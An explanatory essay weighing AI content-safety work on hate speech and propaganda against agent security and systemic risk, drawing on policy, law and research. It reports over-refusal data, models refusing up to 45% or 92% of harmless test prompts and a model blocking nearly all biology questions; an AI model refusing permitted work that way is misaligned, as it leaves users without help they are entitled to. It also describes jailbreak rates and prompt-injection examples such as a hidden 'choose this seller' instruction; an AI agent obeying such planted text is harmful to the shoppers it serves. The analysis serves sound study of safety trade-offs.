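# Is AI safety work on hate speech and propaganda a distraction from security and systemic risk?

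## What content safety, security and systemic risk mean

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. A chatbot may write racist abuse on request or produce propaganda for a government that conceals its role, and a program that shops and pays for its owner may send the money to a thief. As companies give AI models more to do in payments, trade and finance, some critics argue that developers spend too much effort on offensive and misleading content and too little on protecting the systems that move money. Their opponents answer that hate speech and propaganda already hurt people, and that many of the same tools guard against both kinds of harm.

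The two sides often use the same words to mean different things. Researchers use "safety" in at least three senses. "Systemic risk" has one meaning in finance and two others in European law, one of which covers hate speech.

### Three senses of "AI safety"

Before Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) could audit test and training material in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, they had to sort out what researchers meant by "safety". Some meant content safety, which means detecting and measuring hateful, harassing, sexually explicit or extremist output, misinformation, and material related to self-harm. Others meant resistance to jailbreaking, the use of trick prompts to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Still others meant agentic or operational safety, which concerns whether someone can get a model with access to tools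 to commit fraud or leak private data.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Onuoha and colleagues cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which a 2023-generation model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In 2026, Marx and Dunaiski found that newer models mostly withstood a single translated prompt, but in conversations of several turns they still gave harmful answers roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language. These figures don't measure fraud risk. An international group of government testers has examined agents in Swahili for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, but that exercise did not test for hate speech in the language.

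*Content safety* is work to stop AI systems from producing or spreading harmful text, images, audio or video. *AI security* is work to protect AI systems, and anything connected to them, from deliberate attack and misuse. Jailbreaking concerns both, because it is an attack that may be used to produce hateful text. Operational safety is wider than security because it also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent misreading its instructions and making an unwanted purchase.

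### How a content-safety system works

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the stages at Anthropic, the large developer that makes the Claude models. Because it is the company's account of its own practice, it is a better guide to how the safeguards are designed than to how well they work.

The process starts with written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from promoting hateful behaviour, spreading disinformation or running networks of fake accounts. It also bans writing malware, running scams and breaking into financial systems. Staff look for weak spots in the rules by working with outside specialists, in fields such as terrorism and child safety, and testing how the model answers difficult prompts. In one such exercise during the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined when Claude might give out-of-date information. Anthropic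 then added a banner that pointed people with election questions to an authoritative source.

Developers next turn the rules into training data. For refusal training, people or other models write example requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful, and mark which answers are better. Training then adjusts the model until it tends to give better answers. Many developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to do the marking at scale. Anthropic can update its reward models when testers find a harmful pattern. Developers do not always want the model to refuse. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who bring up self-harm, so that it would not simply end the conversation.

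Before releasing a system, developers run routine evaluations and red-team it, which means trying to make it fail or misbehave. Anthropic's tests include clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations; models grade the answers, and people check the grading. When the company examined a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that spammers could use the tool to produce and send more spam. It built new detection methods and gave itself the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts. The same review also led it to add protection against prompt injection, an attack that hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

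Training does not always work, so classifiers also monitor the model in use. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic runs several at once over trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and each classifier detects one type of violation. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it, and staff can warn the user or close the account. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes flag harmless requests.

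Some abuse is visible only when many posts or interactions are viewed together. A single political post can look ordinary, but thousands from linked accounts may form an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign to change what people believe or do. Anthropic therefore summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account. It uses the same technique to look for harmful hacking.

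At Anthropic, the same policy and team, and many of the same tools, deal with both hate speech and hacking. This complicates the critics' case, because work that looks like content safety from outside may also be security work.

### What an AI agent is, and how one buys a pair of shoes

A model on its own turns inputs into outputs. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" for an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through multi-step tasks, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. The paper warns that other authors define its terms differently. The ability to act matters most in this dispute because an agent can do harm through a tool without producing any objectionable text. It can do so inside an automated economic system, meaning a market, payment network or business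 process in which software makes and carries out decisions with little human review.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. This example comes from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for an open standard that began with a contribution from Google. The standard's designers started from the problem that payment systems are built for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

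Content safety applies when the shopper makes a request. A model that follows rules like Anthropic's should decline if the shopper wants counterfeit goods or a forged identity card. A request for shoes is acceptable, so the agent repeats back its understanding of the request and the shopper confirms it, with a fingerprint for instance, on a "trusted surface". This is a screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model handling the exchange. Security begins with this confirmation, which produces two signed digital documents called mandates. One sets conditions on the goods and the other on the payment, such as a budget and a choice of card. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent cannot use them, and the designers recommend that they expire as soon as the task allows.

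The agent then searches, and reads product pages, reviews and offers written by strangers. Both kinds of protection apply here. Fake reviews are deceptive content, and a content filter may catch some of them. But a page may also contain a hidden instruction for the agent, such as "choose this seller". A classifier built to find abuse would be unlikely to flag that line, because nothing in it is hateful or obscene.

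When the price reaches $95, the shop sends a signed statement of the order. The agent signs its acceptance and links it to the shop's statement with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the statement. The company that holds the shopper's payment details compares the payment with the signed limits before it releases a credential. The shop confirms that the order matches its offer and meets the shopper's conditions, and the shop's payment processor checks that the credential covers this purchase. The card issuer approves the charge, and receipts go out. These checks are all security measures. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires conventional, predictable code for them, even where a language model handles the rest of a company's part in the transaction, because the designers consider the agent itself "a potential attacker".

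The checks confirm that a purchase fits the conditions the shopper signed, but not that it was a good purchase. If a hidden instruction steered the agent from a seller at $80 to one at $95, and the conditions allowed both, every signature would still be valid. The signatures also don't determine who bears a loss. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that Mastercard launched an option in September that lets an agent buy online without checking in before each purchase. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or fraudulent purchase, the company pointed to its record of the cardholder's instructions and did not name a responsible party.

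Few people shop this way yet. Sataua cites a survey, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, similarly distinguished between shopping with AI and letting it pay in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Common standards are also at an early stage. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced that it would draw up rules for how agents identify themselves and pay. In consumer payments, then, the critics want to protect systems that companies are still building. That weakens any claim about present losses, but it is also a reason to design the protections now.

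### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

A robbed shopper is a security failure. Whether the robbery has anything to do with systemic risk depends on whose definition one takes.

The financial meaning of systemic risk is the narrowest. IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy. The three international financial bodies prepared the report for the G20 governments after the crisis that began in 2007. Under this definition, a fall in share prices that leaves people poorer does not qualify unless it also disrupts a financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they lend less. The original shock may come from outside finance. Institutions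 that are individually small can matter together if they fall into distress at the same time, which is relevant to many AI agents running on the same model.

By this standard, even many thefts from individual shopping agents are not systemic unless they impair payments or another service enough to hurt the wider economy. AI security and systemic risk are therefore separate concerns, though critics of content safety tend to invoke them together. Hate speech also falls outside the definition unless it starts a chain of events that ends in a financial disruption.

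Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk differently. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products that other companies build on it. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. European Commission guidance adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic-risk model, so models that power agents fit the category easily.

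Hateful and deceptive content is harder to classify as a systemic risk. Almost any language model can produce a slur, so it is hard to call that harm specific to the most capable models. Persuasion tailored to millions of people is a better candidate, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and the difficulty of classifying content supports this view.

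The broadest use is in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which obliges very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from their services at least once a year. As CMPF, a centre at the European University Institute that studies media pluralism, points out, the law has no express definition of the term. Lawmakers listed four categories instead:

- the spread of illegal content;
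- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's well-being, together with gender-based violence.

The law's explanatory recitals (Council of the EU, 2022) give illegal hate speech as an example of the illegal content in question. They also direct platforms to pay particular attention to misleading material, including disinformation, even where it is lawful. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) places illegal hate speech among the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. However, the law's list of systemic risks has not produced a shared concept of the term. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, platforms used inconsistent methods in their November 2024 reports and made little effort to define systemic risk itself.

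These duties fall on platforms and search engines, where content spreads, while the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk fall on the companies that develop models. The Act's *Recital 136* connects the two, since measures that make AI-generated material detectable are meant to help large platforms deal with risks such as disinformation in elections.

The meaning of the claim that content safety distracts from systemic risk depends on how systemic risk is defined. Under the Digital Services Act, the claim is close to a contradiction, because hate speech and disinformation are among the systemic risks that platforms must assess. Under the AI Act, it depends on whether a given harm needs a highly capable model. The claim contrasts two different things only if systemic risk has its financial meaning, or the slightly wider meaning of a failure that spreads until a whole system stops working.

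Neither side can settle the question by choosing a definition. European lawmakers could put hate speech on their list of systemic risks without showing that it does as much damage as a banking crisis. The financial bodies' 2009 report covered only financial services, which does not imply that hate speech is harmless. Defenders of content safety can cite the Digital Services Act to show that lawmakers take the harm seriously. But neither the Act nor the critics' appeal to the word "systemic" establishes whether another hour of work on hate speech would prevent more harm than an hour spent on securing payments.

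## The argument that content safety is a distraction

The strongest version of the critics' argument is about where additional work would achieve the most. AI developers have limited staff, computing power and management attention, so an engineer who spends a month training a model to refuse requests for racist jokes cannot spend that month making agents harder to hijack. Another month on jokes would achieve little, because anyone who wants a racist joke can write one without a model. The same month spent on agents could achieve much more, because agents work at the speed of software and a trick that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands of others before anyone notices. Critics can therefore argue that the developer should move the engineer to agent security without claiming that hate speech is harmless.

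Few people have argued in full that content safety is a distraction. Most of its public critics object to something narrower, such as the use of the word "safety" for unrelated problems or the politics of the people who write the rules. A developer could accept either complaint without moving any engineers off content safety work.

### Different problems, different names

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, gathered several of these complaints for the news site Semafor, soon after Google's Gemini model drew America's founding fathers as Black. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing that and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he thought people usually do better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who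 directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with threats to human survival, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

The practical case for separate names is good. Onuoha and colleagues point out that a reader of the government testers' work on agents in Swahili could easily assume it covers safety in general. A company could make the opposite mistake and lose money. It might hear that a model is "safe", meaning that the model declines abusive requests, and let it make purchases with a credit card.

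But separate names do not settle which kind of work should get the next engineer. Yudkowsky is concerned about extinction and was not asking for more work on payments. By his reasoning, the security of a shopping agent would need a third name. He also suggested that researchers who study AI bias were broadening the vocabulary to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but Albergotti reports no evidence for this.

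Albergotti's own argument is about institutions. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm. If it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions, it would probably do all of them badly. Albergotti also sees a political danger, because the people who try to keep criminals from building bioweapons would have to defend the ethnic mix in a chatbot's pictures too, and could lose support over it. The same could happen to a team that secures payments. However, a developer could avoid much of this danger by separating the teams, without taking anyone off content work.

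Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has a related fear. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano worries that companies will present extremely cautious and inoffensive systems as alignment's great successes, and that people frustrated by those systems will turn against alignment itself. But Christiano also sees a use for content work. Existing models often produce offensive text against their developers' wishes, so researchers can use a real failure to test methods that may later prevent far worse ones. Stephen Casper, replying to Christiano, agrees about the backlash but disputes the general idea that near-term safety work is separate from work on existential risk. If content work helps researchers prepare for more serious problems, moving people out of it would sacrifice some of that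 preparation, which the critics' argument leaves out.

### Content rules as politics

Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the confusion of terms was deliberate. Solana said it benefits people preoccupied with diversity, who he said are good at getting their way in bureaucracies. His example was a complaint that too few Muslim women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. That complaint is about representation in images, and a person could share Solana's irritation with it and still want a model to refuse to write threats against Muslims.

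Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues against work on hate speech and misinformation in an essay published on the firm's website and described by Fortune (2023) as a manifesto. He concedes that no platform can allow everything, since every country bans some content and nearly every society rules out child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company has a system for suppressing a particular slur, or a false report that the pope has died, government agencies and pressure groups will demand that it suppress more and more. Andreessen says he watched this happen in social media and regards it as inevitable. He expects the fight over AI to matter much more, because he thinks AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

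The essay bases the word "inevitable" on his experience of social media. It doesn't compare companies or countries, some of which might have drawn a line and kept to it. His forecast about a control layer also supports the critics' argument for security. If AI is going to control everything, it matters a great deal who can break into it, which would be a reason to spend more on security whatever one thinks of speech rules.

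Andreessen accepts one of the five common fears about AI that he discusses. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do harm. Propaganda is therefore a problem for his position, because a hostile government's covert AI campaign is both misinformation, which he does not want companies to police, and an example of the harm he expects from hostile states.

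Solana and Andreessen's objection to content safety is about values. They think much of it does little good or does harm, and they would presumably think so even if agents never handled money.

### The security version

It is hard to find a named author who says outright that developers should shift effort from hate speech and propaganda to the systems that move money. Simon Willison, an independent researcher and software developer, comes closest. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts that began in 2022, Willison (2025) insists that prompt injection is an attack on applications built with models, not on the models themselves. In one of his examples, an app passes a user's text to a model with an instruction to translate it into French. The user asks in that text for the language of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, and the model does so. The result is harmless here, but if the app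 can read email or spend money, the same weakness lets a stranger give it orders.

Willison also explains why partial success is less useful in security than it may be elsewhere. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining one per cent and use it. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 attempts to hijack an agent may only delay a thief, who needs one that works and can then repeat it. The same success rate is often more useful against abusive messages, because it spares the intended recipients nearly all of the abuse.

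The difference supports the critics' belief that agents need attention, but it complicates their remedy. Willison doubts that better filters will solve the problem and prefers to limit what an agent can do. He welcomed Meta's rule that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, reaching sensitive systems or data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. He then objected that an agent with only the first and third powers could still do damage. A specialist in hate speech classifiers who moved to security and built more classifiers might therefore contribute less than the critics expect.

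Willison does not call content work a distraction. The closest he comes to ranking it against security is in an interview summarised by the Feedforward Member Podcast, which lists among its takeaways that jailbreaks often lead to harmless outcomes. Others complain that too few people talk about prompt injection, as the interviewer does when introducing the topic in RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. This does not show that work on hate speech is the cause, since engineers may simply prefer building new products to securing old ones.

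The claim that large losses are coming is also based mostly on expectation. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a podcast interview with a researcher who studies attacks on AI, the host relays technologist Alex Komoroske's opinion that there has been no massive attack only because adoption is at an early stage. He may be right, but we would also expect no massive attack so far if the danger were smaller than he thinks, so the lack of one isn't evidence for his view.

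Critics have also made the opposite charge for years. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) reviews criticism that long-term, existential risks draw attention away from present-day misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. Anyone competing for a shared budget can call a rival's problem a distraction, so the accusation is convincing only when supported by a comparison of what each side's work achieves.

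### How "safety" came to include hate speech

Some critics describe content safety as an intrusion into a field that used to be about something else. Andreessen writes that worries about harmful output branched off from the fear of killer AI and then partly took over the movement. Albergotti gives a similar history, in which the phrase "AI safety" was used mainly by a small group concerned with catastrophe for most of a decade.

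Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the history was the reverse. She said academic researchers and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had worked on safe algorithmic systems first, and had always defined safety broadly. The British government tried to narrow the term in 2023, when it announced an institute concerned with technical problems in future advanced systems. Nelson contrasted this with American policy, which covered young people's mental health, the surveillance of workers and fraud against older consumers. Because it covers such fraud, a broad definition of safety already includes some of the financial harm that the critics want developers to take more seriously.

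Both histories may be accurate, since a social network's moderation team could work on "safety" for years without anyone calling it "AI safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) ask how far current talk about AI has moved from a definition of safety that engineers already use, which avoids the question of who was first.

Their theory comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used "concept creep" to mean the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can creep vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" only for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against someone less powerful. The concept crept vertically when people began applying it to single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults at work and to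 abuse online.

Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial control systems. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage. They argue that AI safety has since broadened because AI systems converse with people, adapt to them and reach millions at once, and so can cause harm that older machines could not.

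Fearnley and Habli discuss hate speech under vertical creep, citing researchers who want safety tests to include it because of its effect on mental wellbeing. They place propaganda under horizontal creep, as a threat to democratic institutions, and put extinction in the same category. By this classification, extinction, Yudkowsky's subject, is as much a later addition to safety as propaganda is, so he cannot use the older engineering meaning to exclude content without also excluding his own subject. That meaning also leaves out some of the security critics' concerns. It covers property mainly as infrastructure, critical resources and equipment, so it fits an attack that disables a payment network better than one that empties a shopper's account.

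Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the wider meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall, but they name both good and bad effects. One benefit is that people who assess risk look at a system's whole effect on its users and on society, including how risks combine. Another is that, because "safety" could mean many things, developers have to state which harms their safety case covers and why it gives some of them priority. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

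Fearnley and Habli say the problems with a broad meaning of "safety" include quarrels between factions and more work than any single discipline could handle. They quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained that an international declaration of 2023 had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress in safety, a practice called "safetywashing". These problems are plausible, and some of them affect security work. But Fearnley and Habli illustrate them mainly with complaints from people such as Tasioulas and Albergotti, and do not show that the broader meaning diverted staff or money from other work.

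### Ranking work by the harm it prevents

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad meaning. They define a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They are looking for the most useful definition, and do not claim that everyone already uses the term this way. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm.

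They argue that the projects share common causes. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text on which developers first train them. A definition of safety that covered only the bomb-making instructions would hide this shared cause. The argument works well for dangerous information but does not easily extend to a hijacked shopping agent. As Willison explains, a model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of numbers and cannot reliably tell them apart. Training the model on perfectly clean text would not remove that weakness.

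Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities in their argument about reducing harm. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, so it ignores projects that address present or smaller harms, however effective they might be. The third considers only projects that use engineering methods, which excludes much work on theory and policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community, which has neither restriction, would prevent the most harm. To the worry that catastrophes would then get less attention, they reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not prevent the most.

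Harding and Kirk-Giannini include hate speech in the field, but they don't reserve any of the budget for it. If an hour spent securing payments prevents more harm than an hour spent on hate speech, their principle supports the critics. Their comparison is also harder to make in practice than in theory, because it assumes a community that can tell which projects prevent the most harm. They themselves note that technical work on existing systems is easier to assess than work on future ones, so a real organisation that tried to rank projects by merit might end up favouring whatever it could measure.

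### The argument as a formula

Once both sides agree to compare the harm prevented, their disagreement is about five quantities. Suppose a developer is considering moving a year of one specialist's time from content safety to security.

- C′ is the marginal value of content work: the harm from content that one more unit prevents.
- S′ is the marginal value of security work: the harm from attacks that one more unit prevents.
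- f is the share of the moved effort that stays useful, given that a specialist in hate speech may know little about payment systems.
- a is the share of content work that also serves security.
- b is the share of security work that also serves content safety.

When the specialist leaves, the developer loses C′ in protection against harmful content. It also loses a × S′ in security, because part of the specialist's old work was helping there already. In the new job only the fraction f of the specialist's effort is useful, which adds f × S′ in security. A share b of that useful work helps with content too, which gives back b × f × C′. The move pays if the gains are larger than the losses. With the security terms on the left and the content terms on the right, the condition is

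S′(f − a) > C′(1 − bf).

Suppose security work is three times as valuable at the margin, so that S′ = 3 and C′ = 1, while a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. If the specialist loses nothing in the move, f = 1. The left side is then 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the right side is 0.9, so the move is clearly worthwhile. If half the effort is wasted, f = 0.5. The left side falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.90, the right side rises to 0.95, and the developer does slightly better by not moving the specialist. These numbers are invented, and the following sections examine the evidence on each term.

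Even so, the example shows that the critics could be right that security work is worth three times as much and still be wrong about moving people to it. With these values, the move breaks even when f is about 0.52. If f is no higher than a, the left side is zero or less, so the move isn't worthwhile however large the advantage in S′.

With new money, however, a developer can hire someone who already knows security. In the same example, a new security specialist prevents 3 units of harm directly and 0.1 through content, for a total of 3.1. A new content specialist prevents 1 directly and 0.6 through security, for a total of 1.6. The developer should then hire for security and leave its present content team where it is. This conclusion is much milder than the claim that content safety is a distraction.

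Andreessen's position corresponds to a negative C′, at least for the rules he regards as censorship. If a unit of content work does 1 unit of harm and the other values stay the same, stopping it gains 1 and loses 0.6 in security, so the developer should stop even if the specialist then does nothing. Someone who agrees with him about speech can therefore reach the critics' conclusion without any view on payments, but this argument gives no one else a reason to accept that conclusion.

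The formula applies to one unit at a time. As people move from content work to security, the most urgent security work gets done and S′ tends to fall, while the gaps they leave in content work raise C′. A developer might therefore be right to move ten specialists but wrong to move an eleventh. The formula also puts stolen savings and racist threats on a single scale, and no measurement can determine how to weigh one against the other.

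## Where the effort goes and whether it could be moved

Critics of content safety usually assume that it takes a large share of developers' effort and that developers could move much of it to security. The formula compares one unit of work with another, so it applies even if the share is small. But if only a handful of people at each company work on hate speech and propaganda, moving all of them would do little for payments.

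### What researchers and developers write about

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted how often different topics come up in AI safety. They wanted to show that the field neglects chatbot addiction and deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI), so they were not taking sides between content and payments.

They first collected technical reports and other documentation from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They searched these for keywords such as "toxic", "derogatory" and "hate", then read the passages to check that the words had the relevant meaning. A developer counted as considering a topic if it discussed the risk, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it. By this generous standard, discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start.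 Malicious use and violent, sexual or illegal content also appeared early. Cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction received more attention in the last two years.

Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%). The two largest areas within safety were "information hazards", which covers misinformation and factual errors, and "discrimination & hate speech". Malicious use came third, and violent, sexual or illegal content fourth, both with substantially fewer papers. Threats to cognition and mental health, including deskilling and addiction, accounted for 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025.

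This ranking gives the critics some support, but both leading areas cover more than content safety. A paper on whether a bank's model lends fairly can fall under discrimination and hate speech, and a paper on why chatbots get dates wrong can fall under information hazards, alongside one on state propaganda. The count may also miss security work. The published keyword for cybersecurity is "cyber", and the list has no term for prompt injection, fraud or payments, so a paper on hijacked shopping agents might count towards safety in general but not towards security. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many conference papers to check by hand, so they used narrower search terms for these and present the results as general trends, not precise numbers.

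An earlier review produced a very different ranking. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of scholarly literature in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They narrowed 2,783 papers to 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk, none of which was hateful or false content. The most common type was "noise and outliers", which includes classifiers that perform badly because some training examples are mislabelled. Adversarial attacks were the sixth most common.

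Much of the difference probably comes from how the papers were searched for. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they excluded papers whose results applied to one narrow use. A paper on detecting hate speech could easily fail both tests. Their search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release set off the boom in language models. The share of AI safety work that deals with content therefore depends heavily on how the person counting defines "AI safety".

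Developers' own reports are closer to what companies do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September runs to more than 200 pages. Its chapter on "safeguards and harmlessness" has 18 pages and covers harmful requests of many kinds, child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections. The chapters on cybersecurity and on agents together have 27 pages, nine of which concern prompt injection. Alignment takes up 49 pages. Security therefore gets more space than content, but page counts are a poor guide to effort, since months of work may take only a paragraph to describe.

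These counts don't measure the staff, money or computing power a company devotes to each topic. Those amounts are unknown, so the critics' claim about content's share of resources remains unproved.

Even if work on hate speech and propaganda were shown to take up a large share of safety effort, that would not show where the effort should go instead. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) also complain that safety researchers put harmful content and manipulation first, but they want more work on how AI affects jobs. Like Chalkidis and Søgaard, they include cybersecurity among the topics that already get priority.

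### What wrongly refused requests cost users

Content rules also have a downside for users, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured this in August for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prompts came from ten public test sets, whose makers had labelled most of the prompts harmless. An answer counted as a refusal if two other models both classified it as one.

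On XSTest, an older set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and trickier set, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. The prompts in both sets were chosen because they are likely to confuse a model, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Jordan reports the rates by test set and not by topic, so it is unclear how many refusals came from rules on hateful or misleading content.

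Models rarely refuse plain medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, four models explicitly refused between 0% and 0.44% of open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, had the highest rate, refusing 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili.

In biology research, by contrast, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These percentages come from just 12 prompts, each tried five times, but companies differed widely. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts in the test, including those outside the harmless group.

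Anthropic later went further on purpose, releasing Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that stopped almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It did so because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of a broader set of economically useful tasks went to the weaker model. Most users may have noticed less, since Anthropic reported, in a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no such switch.

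*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. By September, Anthropic found that its latest model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while its cybersecurity classifiers still blocked some harmless work. The next version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), still restricts both biology and cybersecurity, though approved organisations can apply for fuller access.

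The highest refusal rates here therefore come from rules against weapons and hacking, not from rules about hate speech. This suggests that a shift towards security may not make models less restrictive. The problem matters less for payments, where much of the protection can come from limits on what an agent may spend, such as a signed budget of $100, which don't depend on a classifier's estimate of what the user intends.

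A developer that wants fewer wrong refusals also has to know which part of its system causes them. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts in Jordan's test, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier blocked a further 17.4%. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not have changed the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of the failures.

### What developers could move

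Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the current division of effort, though they say the list relies heavily on their own perception. The reasons are still useful here because some would be much harder for a developer to change than others.

The law is the hardest constraint to change. A manager cannot reassign work that the law requires, such as complying with rules on discrimination and illegal content. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's law on advanced AI and for the EU code of practice. In its September tests, it scored a model's ability to run an influence operation against a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the code. Some work on propaganda is therefore tied to legal duties. The EU code gives less protection to work on hate speech, because hate speech fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk less well. A duty to assess a risk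 also doesn't set the number of people who must work on it, so a developer might comply with a smaller team.

Commercial pressure is another of the five reasons. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies want products that users trust and feel comfortable with, so they have a motive to reduce both false and offensive answers. A retailer would not want its customer-service chatbot to insult people, and advertisers might object to their ads appearing beside abuse. This argument rests on incentives, not sales data. If it is right, some content work pays for itself, and a company that cut it could have less money for security.

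Two more of their reasons support the critics. Hateful text is easier to identify than a slow harm such as deskilling, and researchers already have labelled examples and standard tests for it, so they can expect quick progress and publishable results. Some of the effort may therefore go to content because the work is convenient, whether or not it prevents the most harm. Detection of toxic language has also improved considerably, which may mean that the easiest gains are gone and another year's work would be less valuable. But developers cannot stop this work and keep what they have gained. Overall, across the kinds of harmful request it tests, Anthropic found that its September model gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

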